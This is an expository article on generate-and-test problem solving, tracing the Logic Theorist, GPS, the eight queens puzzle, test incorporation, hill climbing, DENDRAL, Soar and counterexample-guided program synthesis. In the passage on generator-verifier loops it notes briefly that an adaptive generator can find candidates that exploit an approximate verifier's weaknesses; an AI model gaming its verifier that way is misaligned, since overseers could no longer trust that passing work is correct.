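# Generate-and-test: proposing and criticising solutions as a model of problem solving in machines and people

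## What generate-and-test is and where the idea came from

Generate-and-test is a way of solving problems in which one process, the generator, proposes candidate solutions and another, the critic, checks them against the goal. A caretaker who tries key after key in a door is using it, and so is a program that writes ten versions of a function and keeps one that passes its tests. A candidate is a proposed solution, complete or partial, that the critic has not yet checked. The method requires little knowledge, only a way to produce candidates and a way to recognise a solution.

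In the mid-1950s, three American researchers, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, built one of the first artificial intelligence programs around this loop. Soon afterwards they proposed the program as a theory of how people think, so the loop was part of both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology from the start. Many systems built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) still run some version of it, and psychologists still disagree about how much of human problem solving it explains.

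### Problems, algorithms and heuristics

In a 1957 conference paper, *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine*, Newell, Shaw and Simon defined a problem in terms of a set of possible solutions, P, and a smaller set within it, S, of actual solutions. The solver has a generator, which produces members of P one at a time, and a test, which determines whether a given member belongs to S. It has no list of either set, and solves the problem by finding a member of P that passes the test.

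Their example is a combination safe. P contains every setting of the dials, and S contains the setting that opens the door. Anybody can produce settings by turning the dials and test them by pulling the handle, but nobody can work out the right setting from the handle. A lock with three dials of a hundred positions each has a million settings, and trying them all at five seconds each takes about 58 days. On average the door opens halfway through, provided that the person never repeats a setting and has no idea where in the order the right one lies.

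Someone who tries every setting in numerical order will eventually open the safe, if it has a working combination. Newell, Shaw and Simon used the word "algorithm" for a procedure like this, which guarantees a solution if there is one. (Computer scientists now use the word more loosely, for any definite step-by-step procedure.) Trying the owner's birthday and then her children's is a heuristic, which may open the safe within a minute or not at all.

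Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he wrote in 1960, disliked defining heuristics by their lack of a guarantee. For him a heuristic is any method that improves a solver's performance, whether or not it ever fails. A shortcut that always works therefore counts, while an unreliable method that doesn't help does not. He has a point about the logic, but the 1957 sense stuck, in which a heuristic often helps to find a solution but does not guarantee one.

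### Trial and error in animals

The method is much older than this vocabulary. Around the end of the nineteenth century, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan described in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* how he watched his fox terrier Tony learn to open a garden gate. At first Tony ran up and down a low wall, putting his head out between the railings in one place after another for three or four minutes, until he happened to do it beneath the latch. From then on Morgan left the gate for him to open. It took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before Tony walked straight to the right gap. A visitor who saw only the finished trick, in which Tony put his head under the latch, lifted it and waited for the gate to swing, might well have thought he understood latches.

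The American psychologist Edward Thorndike tested this sort of observation experimentally. He put hungry cats into small wooden cages with food in sight outside, and rigged the door to open when the cat pulled a loop, pressed a lever or stepped on a platform. The cats clawed at everything until a movement happened to open the door. Over many trials the useless movements dropped out. One cat took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial and 7 seconds on its twenty-fourth. Thorndike released some cats whenever they licked themselves, and they learned that too, though licking has no understandable connection with opening a door. An animal can evidently learn from a success without understanding why it succeeded.

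Each movement that Thorndike's cats made was a candidate solution, and the test was whether the door opened. As far as anyone could see, the cats could not test a movement without making it. A person can propose a step on paper, find that it doesn't help and cross it out, and a chess player can do the same in their head. An observer can see little of this kind of trial and error, which is one reason psychologists found it hard to study before they had programs whose intermediate steps they could print.

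### The Logic Theorist and the British Museum algorithm

Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Its problems came from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Finding a proof closely fits Newell, Shaw and Simon's definition of a problem. The possible solutions are sequences of logical expressions. A sequence is a proof if every line is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or a consequence of previous lines under the rules, and a machine can check that line by line. Legal sequences are also easy to produce, but there are so many that searching through them is difficult.

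The 1957 paper illustrates the scale of the problem with the British Museum algorithm, named after the old joke that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce all the museum's books. The algorithm starts with the axioms and applies the rules in every permitted way, producing the shortest proofs first, then those one step longer, and so on. It checks whether the last line of each proof is the target theorem, so it will eventually find a proof if one exists.

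Within 11 proof steps, the algorithm would produce about 1,000 theorems, including only six of the sixty-odd in the *Principia* chapter. The three could only guess how many proofs it would need to cover the chapter, and they guessed a hundred million. The time grows faster than the number of proofs, because at later stages the algorithm has to compare each new expression with all the old ones to weed out duplicates. They estimated the total computing time at hundreds of thousands of years.

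The Logic Theorist ran on the JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation in California that performed about 15,000 operations a second. The program proved theorem 2.01 (if p implies not-p, then not-p) in 10 seconds and theorem 2.45 (if it is false that p or q, then not-p) in 12 minutes. It worked for 23 minutes on theorem 2.31, which only regroups "p or (q or r)" as "(p or q) or r", but failed to prove it.

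The gain came from working backwards from the theorem to things already known. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) follows the program through a small example, the proof that p implies p. The program already has the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the earlier theorem "p implies (p or p)".

- It begins with substitution, that is, it looks for a known theorem that would turn into the target if other expressions replaced its variables. It finds nothing similar enough.
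- It goes on to detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and try to prove A. This leaves it with the task of proving p by itself, which is hopeless, since p is not always true.
- Later it comes to chaining: to prove that a implies c, find a known theorem "a implies b" and then prove "b implies c". The theorem "p implies (p or p)" supplies the first half. What remains is "(p or p) implies p", and that is an axiom.

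Each method proposes part of a proof and leaves a remainder still to be proved. If the remainder matches something known, the program is finished. Otherwise, the program adds the remainder to a list of subproblems and can try the same methods on any of them.

The Logic Theorist was given the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order and proved 38. About half of those proofs took less than a minute each, and the slowest took 45 minutes. Much depended on which theorems the program had in memory. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems, and in fifteen minutes when it had only the axioms and one useful theorem as a hint. With the axioms alone, it failed. Extra theorems could also slow the program down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with every earlier theorem available, and about 15 with only the axioms and theorem 2.16.

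The program gained its speed by giving up the guarantee of finding a proof. Its methods cannot reach theorem 2.13 (p or not-not-not-p) however long it runs, whereas the British Museum algorithm would eventually prove it. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) makes it possible to check how far such results depended on the version of the program. The original 1956 program existed only on paper, and Simon had his wife, his children and his graduate students act out its steps by hand. Moews repaired the published code, ran it on a modern computer, and found that it proves 40 of the 52 theorems. A 1963 rewrite produces 33 correct proofs and two more that rest on doubtful steps. The versions had different bugs and worked under different limits, so the small differences between 40, 38 and 33 mean little. None of the three proves theorem 2.31, although the hand simulations of 1956 had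 led Newell and Simon to expect that the program would prove the chapter's theorems.

The comparison with the British Museum algorithm shows that the Logic Theorist beats the crudest exhaustive search by an enormous factor, but it does not show that heuristics beat algorithms. In 1960 the logician Hao Wang reported a program that used a better algorithm and proved the propositional theorems of *Principia*, which include all these examples, in minutes.

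Newell and colleagues supported the psychological claim by arguing that the program behaves like a person. Both do better with hints and with problems in a helpful order, get stuck in one approach before turning to another, and break a problem into smaller ones. They admitted that the available data allowed only this qualitative comparison. They also thought that the long dispute between those who explained problem solving by trial and error and those who explained it by insight, including the Gestalt psychologists, rested on a confusion. Any search has to take the possibilities in some order, and a solver who has grasped the structure of a problem can use it to choose a good order. On this view, a single program can show both insight and trial and error.

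### Meno's puzzle

Newell and Simon gave a shorter version of the definition in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture on receiving the 1975 Turing Award, the main prize in computing. Stating a problem means designating a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and solving it means generating something that passes the test. They thought this was enough to resolve a puzzle more than two thousand years old.

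In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can inquire into what he does not know. If he already knows it, he has nothing to look for. If he does not, he cannot say what he is looking for and would not recognise it if he found it. Plato's answer, the theory of recollection, is that the soul knew the answer in an earlier existence and is now remembering it. Newell and Simon answer that the puzzle confuses knowing what would count as a solution with knowing the solution. The person at the safe knows he wants the setting that opens the door, which gives him a test, but he has to search to learn which setting that is.

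Having a test for a solution does not, however, provide a way to construct one. They remark that producing at once whatever would satisfy the test is "what we do when we wish and dream". In chess, it is simple to check whether a king is in checkmate, and there are procedures for generating moves, but nobody has one that produces winning moves or strategies on demand.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had drawn a different lesson from the *Meno*. In 1966 he argued that even seeing a problem requires a tacit foreknowledge of what will solve it, which the solver cannot put into words. Simon replied that a test, a generator and some rules of thumb that one can write down are enough. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) revisit this exchange in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. They think that recent AI systems support Simon's view of the test but also support part of Polanyi's view. When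 a trained network proposes solutions and an exact checker accepts or rejects them, the judgement that guides the search lies in the network's learned weights, and nobody can state it as a rule.

Simon's reply seems to answer Meno's own question, because recognising an answer requires only a test. Polanyi's question concerns an earlier stage, when a scientist senses that there is a problem somewhere but may not yet have a test. The definition applies only once somebody has supplied one. Newell and Simon conceded part of this. A generator of moves requires a problem space, which is a set of situations that the solver can represent, together with the moves that lead from one to another. They wrote that how a solver constructs a problem space for a new situation was still a question on the frontier of research.

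### One solution, all of them, or the best

The same generator can serve different tasks. A burglar needs only one combination that works and can stop when he finds it. The lock's manufacturer may want to know whether a second, unintended combination also opens the door, so she has to try all million settings. Finding the best solution takes more than a critic that answers only yes or no, because such a critic cannot rank the candidates it passes. Someone or something has to compare them and also show that no unseen candidate is better.

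The Logic Theorist found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than the one Whitehead and Russell had printed, and Russell was delighted when Simon told him. But the program searched for any proof, and it had no way to determine whether a still shorter one existed.

Sometimes a solver can compare candidates but has no definite goal. Minsky considers a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two candidates. A comparator alone does not define a problem, because no outcome counts as success. But if its preferences are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, one can at least tell a machine to do as well as it can in the time allowed.

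Loops also differ in how much information a rejection gives the generator. The handle of the safe stays shut whether a setting is one position off or wrong on every dial, so a failed trial only rules out one setting. Other critics return more, such as a score, an error message or the line at which a proof breaks down, and the generator can use this to shape its next proposal. Generate-and-test in this form is a solution-critic loop. It needs a generator able to use the feedback. Minsky insisted that even a shrewd comparator gives no improvement over exhaustive search unless the solver also has some idea of which untried candidates resemble the good ones. Newell and Simon considered the steered form normal. They hypothesised that intelligence in general works by generating symbolic structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. The General Problem Solver, the Logic Theorist's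 successor, did this by picking moves that reduce the difference between the present situation and the goal, a heuristic known as means-ends analysis.

Generate-and-test loops now go by several names. *Empirical Explorations* used the terms generators and tests, while *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) uses generators and verifiers. The 2026 paper's examples are programs that must pass unit tests, proofs that go to a proof checker, and mathematical answers that a trained model grades. In round t, the generator proposes a candidate Xₜ, and the verifier returns a score Sₜ and feedback Vₜ. A further quantity, Yₜ, is 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 if it is not, but the loop does not observe it. The 1957 definition did not need Yₜ because its test settled whether a candidate was a solution, as trying a combination on a safe does. A verifier may only approximate the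 truth, and a generator that adapts to the verifier's verdicts can end up finding candidates that exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

"Propose and validate" is another name for this family of methods. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) uses it to describe OSVerify, a system for checking mathematical solutions that *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduced. One component of OSVerify reads a solution and proposes possible errors. Another judges whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The candidates here are objections, and the two components together act as a critic of whatever produced the solution.

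## Moving knowledge from the critic into the generator

The caretaker who tries key after key could label each key once he knows which door it opens, and from then on he would pick the right one first. Programmers can speed up a generate-and-test loop in a similar way by moving a condition from the critic into the generator, so that every candidate already meets it. Computer scientists call this test incorporation.

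### Guessing a number or solving for it

Newell and Simon took their example from school algebra. In the equation AX + B = CX + D, the solver knows A, B, C and D and wants to find X. If the equation is 7X + 3 = 2X + 18, the solver could try whole numbers in order. Zero gives 3 on the left and 18 on the right, one gives 10 and 20, two gives 17 and 22, and three gives 24 on both sides, so X is 3. If the equation were 7X + 3 = 2X + 4, the answer would be one fifth, and a generator that produces only whole numbers would run forever.

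Anyone who remembers some algebra will transform the equation instead. Subtracting 2X from both sides gives 5X + 3 = 18, subtracting 3 gives 5X = 15, and dividing by 5 gives X = 3. The candidates are now equations, and each comes from the one before. The solver chooses each step by comparing the current equation with the form "X = a number". The original equation has an unwanted 2X on the right, so the solver subtracts 2X. The rules of algebra, which hold for every equation of this type, guarantee that no step changes the value of X. As Newell and Simon put it, "though there were a few trials, there was no error". As long as A and C differ, the steps end at X = (D − B)/(A − C), and substituting the answer back only catches slips of arithmetic.

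They still count this as a search, though one that never branches. A solver with ten options at each of six steps faces a million possible sequences, whereas the algebra student has one sensible option at each step. The shortcut works only if the problem has some order. If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, as they are for a burglar facing a well-made safe, no generator could do better than another except by luck.

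### Means-ends analysis and the General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, and in it they turned means-ends analysis, the algebra student's way of choosing steps, into a general method. They had compared the Logic Theorist with transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems, and the people seemed to pay much more attention to the goal when choosing their steps.

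*In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), a survey of Newell's research by two of his collaborators, explains the method with a journey from his department in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. GPS first computes the differences between the current state and the goal. The most important is that the traveller is more than 2,000 miles away. GPS then selects the operator (an action that changes the state) that best reduces this difference, in this case a flight. The traveller can't board yet because she is not at the airport and has no ticket. GPS treats these obstacles, and any others that come up along the way, as new problems and applies the same procedure to them.

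Dietterich and Bennett use a similar journey, from Palo Alto to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*. They compare a naive planner, which generates sequences of actions and then checks whether each one ends in Cambridge, with one that fixes a flight from San Francisco to Boston in the middle of the plan. Fixing the flight excludes every sequence without it and leaves two short gaps to fill. For example, with ten possible actions at each step, there are ten million plans of seven steps. If the fourth step is the flight and the planner can fill the three steps on either side separately, it has to consider at most 1,000 sequences for each gap, or 2,000 in all.

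GPS separated the procedure for solving problems from the description of a particular task, so the same program could work on many tasks. But a programmer still had to supply the states and operators, which meant deciding that tickets matter and the colour of the traveller's suitcase does not. Newell and Simon also saw in their transcripts that people worked differently from GPS. People sometimes sketched a whole solution and filled in the details afterwards, which the original GPS could not do. A later version, Planning GPS, solved a simplified problem first and used the result as a guide, but it never switched between sketch and detail as freely as people did. In puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit, people often chose a step because of some feature of the current position, with little regard for its distance from the goal. This helped lead Newell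 and Simon to write knowledge as separate if-then rules, each with its own conditions.

### Eight queens

The effect of moving parts of a test into the generator is easiest to count in the eight queens puzzle, which dates from 1848. The task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. There are 92 solutions. The table shows how many boards a generator has to produce to cover them all, depending on what it guarantees about each board.

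| What the generator guarantees | Boards | Boards per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Eight queens on different squares | 4,426,165,368 | about 48 million |
| One queen in each column | 16,777,216 | about 182,000 |
| One queen in each column and each row | 40,320 | about 438 |

In the eight queens puzzle, the generator can list every ordering of the numbers 1 to 8, where the first number gives the row of the queen in column one, the second the row of the queen in column two, and so on. The critic then only has to check diagonals. Narrowing the generator this way loses no solutions, because every solution has one queen in each row and column.

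Filling a board whose first two queens attack each other would still be wasteful. Backtracking avoids this by testing partial boards. The textbook chapter *Backtracking* (Ruskey, 2001) starts with a four-by-four board. With the first queen in row 1, the second can go in row 3 or row 4. Row 3 leaves no safe square in the third column. Row 4 leaves one, in row 2, but then the fourth column has none. The program goes back to the first column and moves that queen to row 2. The remaining queens then go in rows 4, 1 and 3, which is a solution.

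On the full board, there are 8 legal arrangements with one queen in the first column, 42 with two queens in the first two columns, and then 140, 344, 568, 550, 312 and 92 as each remaining column is filled. The program visits all 2,056 of these arrangements. To find them, it tries eight squares for each next queen, making 15,720 placements. That is fewer than the 40,320 complete boards, and each trial takes less work because it compares only the new queen with those in place, while a complete board has 28 pairs of queens to compare.

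Knuth (1975), in *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs*, requires that whenever a partial solution passes the test, the shorter one inside it passes too. A failure then rules out every continuation, so the program can drop them all without losing a solution. His example is a puzzle with four cubes whose faces have four colours. The player sets them in a row so that each colour appears once along the top, the bottom, the front and the back. There are 331,776 ways to place the cubes. Symmetry reduces them to 18,432 essentially different ones, and checking for repeated colours after placing each cube leaves 524 cases to examine.

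Many partial tests satisfy Knuth's condition. One that always passes gives plain exhaustive search. A perfect test would pass only partial solutions that can be completed, so the search would never enter a dead end, but each decision might take as much calculation as the search it replaces. The best test usually lies between these extremes. Ruskey wrote a program to fit the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five squares each, into a six-by-ten rectangle. Checking whether a placement cuts off a hole whose area is not a multiple of five can prune that search, but in his experience the check takes more time than it saves.

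His result conflicts with Dietterich and Bennett's claim that test incorporation always improves a program's performance, or at least never worsens it. They could reply that the original test contains no condition about holes, only a condition that implies one. But a programmer incorporating tests will often have to use such implied conditions, and has to measure whether each one saves more work than it adds.

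A program can even solve the queens problem without search. A known formula places the queens, column by column, in rows 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 1, 7 and 5, and similar formulas work for every larger board. A program that uses the formula is as direct as the algebra student, but it finds only one of the 92 solutions.

### Newell's project

In a 1969 paper on ill-structured problems, Newell proposed treating all of artificial intelligence's problem-solving methods as improvements on generate-and-test. He wanted to understand how a method's generality (the range of problems it applies to) relates to its power (how efficiently it solves them). General search methods that need little knowledge of the problem became known as weak methods. Newell and Simon contrast them with linear programming, a technique for finding the best value of a quantity under constraints that are all linear equations or inequalities.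 Linear programming is a strong method that applies only to problems of this form. It may take a lot of computation, but every step brings the solution nearer.

The equation AX + B = CX + D shows why more powerful methods tend to be less general. Someone who guesses whole numbers can solve X³ + X = 30 by changing only the test, and will soon reach 3. Subtracting and dividing was quick because it had the form of the old equation built in, so it doesn't help with the new one.

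Bennett and Dietterich were among the few researchers who took up Newell's project. Their mid-1980s paper, *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, hypothesises that one can derive every method from a naive generate-and-test procedure by a series of test incorporations. To keep this from being trivially true, they limit the naive procedure to a single generator connected to a single test. The generator may contain only the knowledge needed to produce members of some set, and the test only the knowledge needed to recognise solutions. They picture the generator as drawing candidates at random and putting each one back, so it may repeat candidates and cannot detect when it has produced them all.

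This fits the task of finding one solution. It becomes rather strange when the task is to find all of them, because each candidate must be a complete answer, which is now a whole set. The naive generator has to propose sets until one contains every solution and nothing else. Bennett and Dietterich reach the ordinary procedure by moving the check on individual members into the generator, which then keeps each solution it finds. If the task is to find the best solution, they also move the comparison between two candidates into the generator, and the program has to remember only the best so far.

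Most search programs build candidates piece by piece, so the next step is to open up the generator. Inside is a loop that extends partial paths:

- It picks a path from a memory of unfinished ones. At the start, the memory holds only the initial situation.
- It picks a step and checks whether the step is possible from the end of that path.
- It adds the step, saves the longer path, and sends the path to the main test if it is complete.

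Pieces of the test can now go in several places. The generator can propose only steps that are possible from the chosen path, which removes the check in the second stage. If it also prefers steps that reduce the difference from the goal, the result is means-ends analysis. If it always extends the path it saved last, the result is depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then returns to the most recent alternative. The backtracking program for the queens works this way.

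Means-ends analysis supports the hypothesis well, because the description of the goal was part of the test. The derivation of depth-first search is less convincing. "Take the newest path" contains no information about what a solution looks like, so it is hard to see which part of the test has moved. The rule seems to be a decision about the order of work, which a programmer could have made without looking at the test.

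### Why hill climbing does not fit

Bennett and Dietterich found a clearer counterexample themselves. Simple hill climbing starts from some candidate, makes the first single change it finds that improves the candidate, and repeats this from the new one until no single change helps. It is sure to reach the best candidate only if the landscape has a single peak and no flat regions, where neighbouring candidates score the same.

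The best candidate must beat every other candidate, but a hill climber compares its current candidate only with those one move away. This local comparison is enough only if a candidate that beats all its neighbours also beats every other candidate. That assumption involves both the moves, which belong to the generator, and the comparison, which belongs to the test, so it can't be derived by rearranging the test alone.

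For example, six positions in a row might have scores of 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 and 6. A climber that starts at the left end and moves one place at a time goes to the second position, scores 4, and stops because both neighbours score less. The second, fourth and sixth positions are all peaks. If the climber can move one or two places, it can go from the second position to the fourth, and from there to the sixth. The sixth is now the only peak, because every other position has a better one within reach. Only the generator's moves have changed, not the candidates or their scores.

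The derivation works once the missing assumptions are stated. It replaces the original test with "better than every neighbour" and then builds the new test into the path-extending generator in the usual way. But this replacement is a reformulation that relies on a fact contained in neither the generator nor the original test, so the hypothesis as stated is false. Bennett and Dietterich concluded that a general theory of methods needs such reformulations as well as test incorporation.

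Dietterich and Bennett ran into the same difficulty with a small database problem, the search for all pairs of full brothers. The naive program lists every combination of two possible brothers, a mother and a father, and then checks their sexes and parentage. For a thousand people, that means a trillion combinations. A far quicker program starts with a male, looks up his parents and then looks up their other children. Dietterich and Bennett derive this program by incorporation, but they can't derive the obvious refinement of stopping after two parents. The test requires brothers to share two parents, but it doesn't include the fact that people have only two.

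Minsky's comparator can beat exhaustive search only if there is a way to identify which untried candidates resemble the good ones. He called this a heuristic connection. In the row of six positions, it is the rule that fixes which moves the climber may make. Where a good connection exists, hill climbing has a great advantage, because the effort of finding which way is up grows only in proportion to the number of quantities the solver can adjust, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

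Minsky thought that on really difficult problems, finding any significant peak is usually harder than dealing with false peaks, which people often supposed were the main obstacle to machine learning by this method. He described a "mesa phenomenon", named after flat-topped hills, in which a small change to a candidate usually makes either no difference or a very large one. Small steps then keep the search on the flat, where it gains no information, and a search with steps big enough to leave the flat is hardly hill climbing any more. The combination safe is an extreme case, because all but one of its million settings score the same. Minsky's remedy was to look for other methods or for a different heuristic connection.

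With a suitable score and choice of moves, hill climbing easily solves the queens puzzle for a million queens on a board of matching size, far more than backtracking can manage. The program puts one queen in each column, scores the arrangement by counting the attacks, and repeatedly moves the queen with the most conflicts to the square in its column where it has the fewest. If it gets stuck, it starts again from another arrangement.

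### DENDRAL

In the 1960s, Joshua Lederberg, Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford University began to apply the same idea to chemistry with a program called DENDRAL. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into charged fragments and records their masses as a spectrum. Chemists who know a compound's formula, meaning how many atoms of each element it contains, can use the spectrum to work out how the atoms are joined. DENDRAL did this in three stages, called plan, generate and test. It first derived constraints from the spectrum, such as groups of atoms that the molecule must or must not contain. A generator then listed the structures that satisfied these constraints. Finally, the program predicted how each structure would break up and compared the predictions with the recorded spectrum.

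Dietterich and Bennett attribute DENDRAL's success to the constraints it extracted from the spectrum. Given only the formula, they report, the generator CONGEN typically produced millions of structures. For example, there are 14,715,813 ways to join the atoms of C₂₀H₄₃N, ignoring their arrangement in space. If the nitrogen atom is known to carry two methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogens), 830,219 remain. If the other eighteen carbons are also known to form an unbranched chain, nine remain, which differ only in where the nitrogen is attached. Using the same facts to filter the structures afterwards would leave the same nine, but the program would first have to generate all 14,715,813.

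DENDRAL was one of the few programs of its day that Newell and Simon credited with expert performance, and it became the model for the expert systems that followed. Bennett and Dietterich examined several of these systems and attributed their strength to knowledge that specialists and programmers had put into the generators during development. The programs had not worked out for themselves which knowledge to include.

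### Incorporation during a run

A programmer can move a condition from the critic into the generator only if she has access to the inside of both. The burglar can't do this because he can't see inside the lock. Bennett and Dietterich give the opposite case of a reader who steps through a bulletin board's messages one at a time. He knows which messages matter to him but has no way to put that knowledge into the program that displays them.

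Even the burglar can keep a record of the settings that have failed. If he turns the dials at random without one, he needs a million attempts on average to open a safe with a million settings. With a record, he never repeats a setting and needs about half a million. Bennett and Dietterich count this as test incorporation too, because the result of each test changes what the generator produces later. Unlike in the earlier cases, the information becomes available only during the search.

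The gain is much greater when the critic answers with more than yes or no. A player guessing a number from 1 to 100 who hears only "right" or "wrong" needs about fifty guesses on average. With "too high" or "too low", the player can shrink the interval after each guess, and needs at most seven guesses by always choosing the middle. Each answer reveals part of the test, which the player builds into the generator by moving one end of the interval.

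Dietterich and Bennett argue that no program could perform such improvements on every loop, because it would have to determine whether two arbitrary programs always give the same results, which no program can do. Improving a loop can also take more time than it saves. To look up a number in a sorted list, an improver might read the entire list in advance and build the answer into the generator. The generator would then respond instantly, but reading the list takes longer than an ordinary search. Dietterich and Bennett therefore imagine another program above the improver to decide when its work is worthwhile, another above that, and so on without end, though any real system has to stop at some level.

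Soar, a general problem-solving system that Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom developed from 1982, performs one kind of incorporation automatically. Newell and Laird first built it to support what they called the universal weak method, in which a single core program behaves like hill climbing or means-ends analysis depending on the task knowledge available to it, without explicitly choosing between weak methods. Bennett and Dietterich objected that this merges methods without explaining how a weak one becomes strong. They saw more promise in chunking, the learning mechanism that Soar later acquired.

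Soar stores its knowledge in if-then rules. When the rules do not settle what to do next, it reaches an impasse and sets a subgoal to resolve it, often by searching. A process called chunking then stores the result as a new rule, whose conditions describe the circumstances that led to the result. When those circumstances recur, Soar applies the rule and skips the search. Training a language model on its own verified answers has a similar purpose, but it adjusts numerical weights instead of adding a rule.

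Newell and Rosenbloom first developed chunking to explain why people speed up with practice along a power-law curve in a wide range of tasks. The curve alone can't establish that people learn by chunking, since other processes might produce the same shape.

Laird and Rosenbloom report a practical trial on part of R1, an expert system that configured customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. They and Newell rebuilt this part in Soar, using general task knowledge that was slow to apply. Chunking turned this knowledge into fast, specific rules like those programmers had previously written by hand.

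## What a critic reports and what its mistakes cost

How much a generator can learn during a run depends on what the critic returns after each trial. Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and the generator proposes one that always returns the first. A critic that runs this program on ten pairs could report the outcome in five ways.

| Form of the report | Example |
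|---|---|
| Verdict | The program is wrong |
| Score | It passes 6 of 10 tests |
| Verdict on each part | It passes tests 1 to 6 and fails tests 7 to 10 |
| Counterexample | For the inputs 0 and 1, it returns 0 |
| Comment in words | It ignores the second number |

A verdict of only "accept" or "reject" usually carries very little information. An outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so the toss of a fair coin carries one bit. If one candidate in 1,000 is correct, an acceptance carries about 10 bits and a rejection about 0.0014. Almost all the verdicts are rejections, so the average is about 0.011 bits, and nearly 90 verdicts provide about as much information as one coin toss.

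The number of tests passed, from 0 to 10, can carry up to 3.5 bits, and separate verdicts on the ten tests can carry up to 10. Critics seldom reach these limits, which assume that every possible report is equally likely. The number of bits doesn't show whether the generator can use them. A score lets a hill climber compare two candidates but doesn't indicate what to change, whereas a list of failed tests at least suggests where to look. A critic can also give separate verdicts on parts of the candidate, such as the lines of a proof. A comment in words may be the most useful report, because it can name the cause of a failure. But the generator has to be able to interpret the comment, and a critic whose verdict is right may still be wrong about the cause.

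### The safe that clicks

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, showed how much difference a verdict on each part can make. His example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ trials on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there and go on to the second. This takes about 50 trials per dial, or about 500 in all. At one trial a second, the blind search would take about 1.6 trillion years and the search with clicks about eight minutes.

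A display showing only how many dials were right would be almost as helpful, because the burglar could turn one dial until the number went up. In both cases, each dial's effect on the report doesn't depend on the positions of the others. If a click came only when both dials in a pair were right, each pair would take about 5,000 trials and the whole safe about 25,000.

Simon connected this with what he called nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact weakly but not negligibly. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in a few hours, while those across the whole building take days. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through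 an overall quantity, such as their average temperature.

The clicking safe is the extreme case, in which the dials do not interact at all. In a nearly decomposable safe, turning one dial might shift the right setting of another by a notch. The burglar could still set the dials one at a time, then go through them again to make small corrections. This would not work on the ordinary safe, because its handle shows only whether all ten dials are right.

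Simon compared progress that a solver can recognise with the work of a watchmaker called Hora, who builds watches of 1,000 parts from stable units of ten. His rival Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, but he undercounted Hora's work, and the exact figure is nearer 2,000. A safe that clicks when a dial is set correctly lets a burglar keep his progress, as a finished unit does for Hora. Simon warned that the safe example may exaggerate the saving, because it assumes that all combinations are equally likely at the start.

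### Learning from counterexamples

In program synthesis, a computer writes a program to meet a formal specification. One widely used method relies on counterexamples. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), it originated in program sketching, where a person writes part of a program and the computer fills the gaps.

The search for a program that returns the larger of two numbers is small enough to follow by hand. The specification requires an output that is at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. The inputs a and b are digits from 0 to 9, and the generator has five programs, in this order: return a; return b; return a + b; return the smaller number; return the larger number.

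1. The generator has no examples yet, so it proposes "return a". The checker searches for an input on which this fails and finds a = 0, b = 1, where the program returns 0.
2. The next candidate has to be right for the inputs 0 and 1. "Return b" is right there, but it fails for 1 and 0, where it also returns 0.
3. The next candidate has to be right for both pairs. "Return a + b" gives 1 each time, as it should. It fails for 1 and 1, where it returns 2.
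4. "Return the smaller number" gives 0 for the inputs 0 and 1, so the generator drops it without consulting the checker. "Return the larger number" is right for all three pairs. The checker finds no failure among the 100 possible inputs, and the loop stops.

Each counterexample rules out the candidate that prompted it and every other program that gets that input wrong. The pair 0 and 1 ruled out the first program and later the fourth. The generator thus takes over the specification one input at a time, which is called test incorporation.

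Practical systems usually check a candidate with a solver for logical formulas, as *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes, instead of trying every input. The solver either finds an input that violates the specification or proves that there is none. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) points out that the loop must end if the candidates and inputs consist of a fixed number of yes-or-no variables. Each new candidate meets the specification on all the earlier counterexamples, so no counterexample can come up twice. The loop is not guaranteed to end if there are infinitely many candidates.

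*Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) proves that a loop whose checker always returns the smallest counterexample succeeds on exactly the same sets of candidate programs as a loop with an ordinary checker. The proof concerns which programs a loop can eventually find, so choosing counterexamples carefully might still save rounds.

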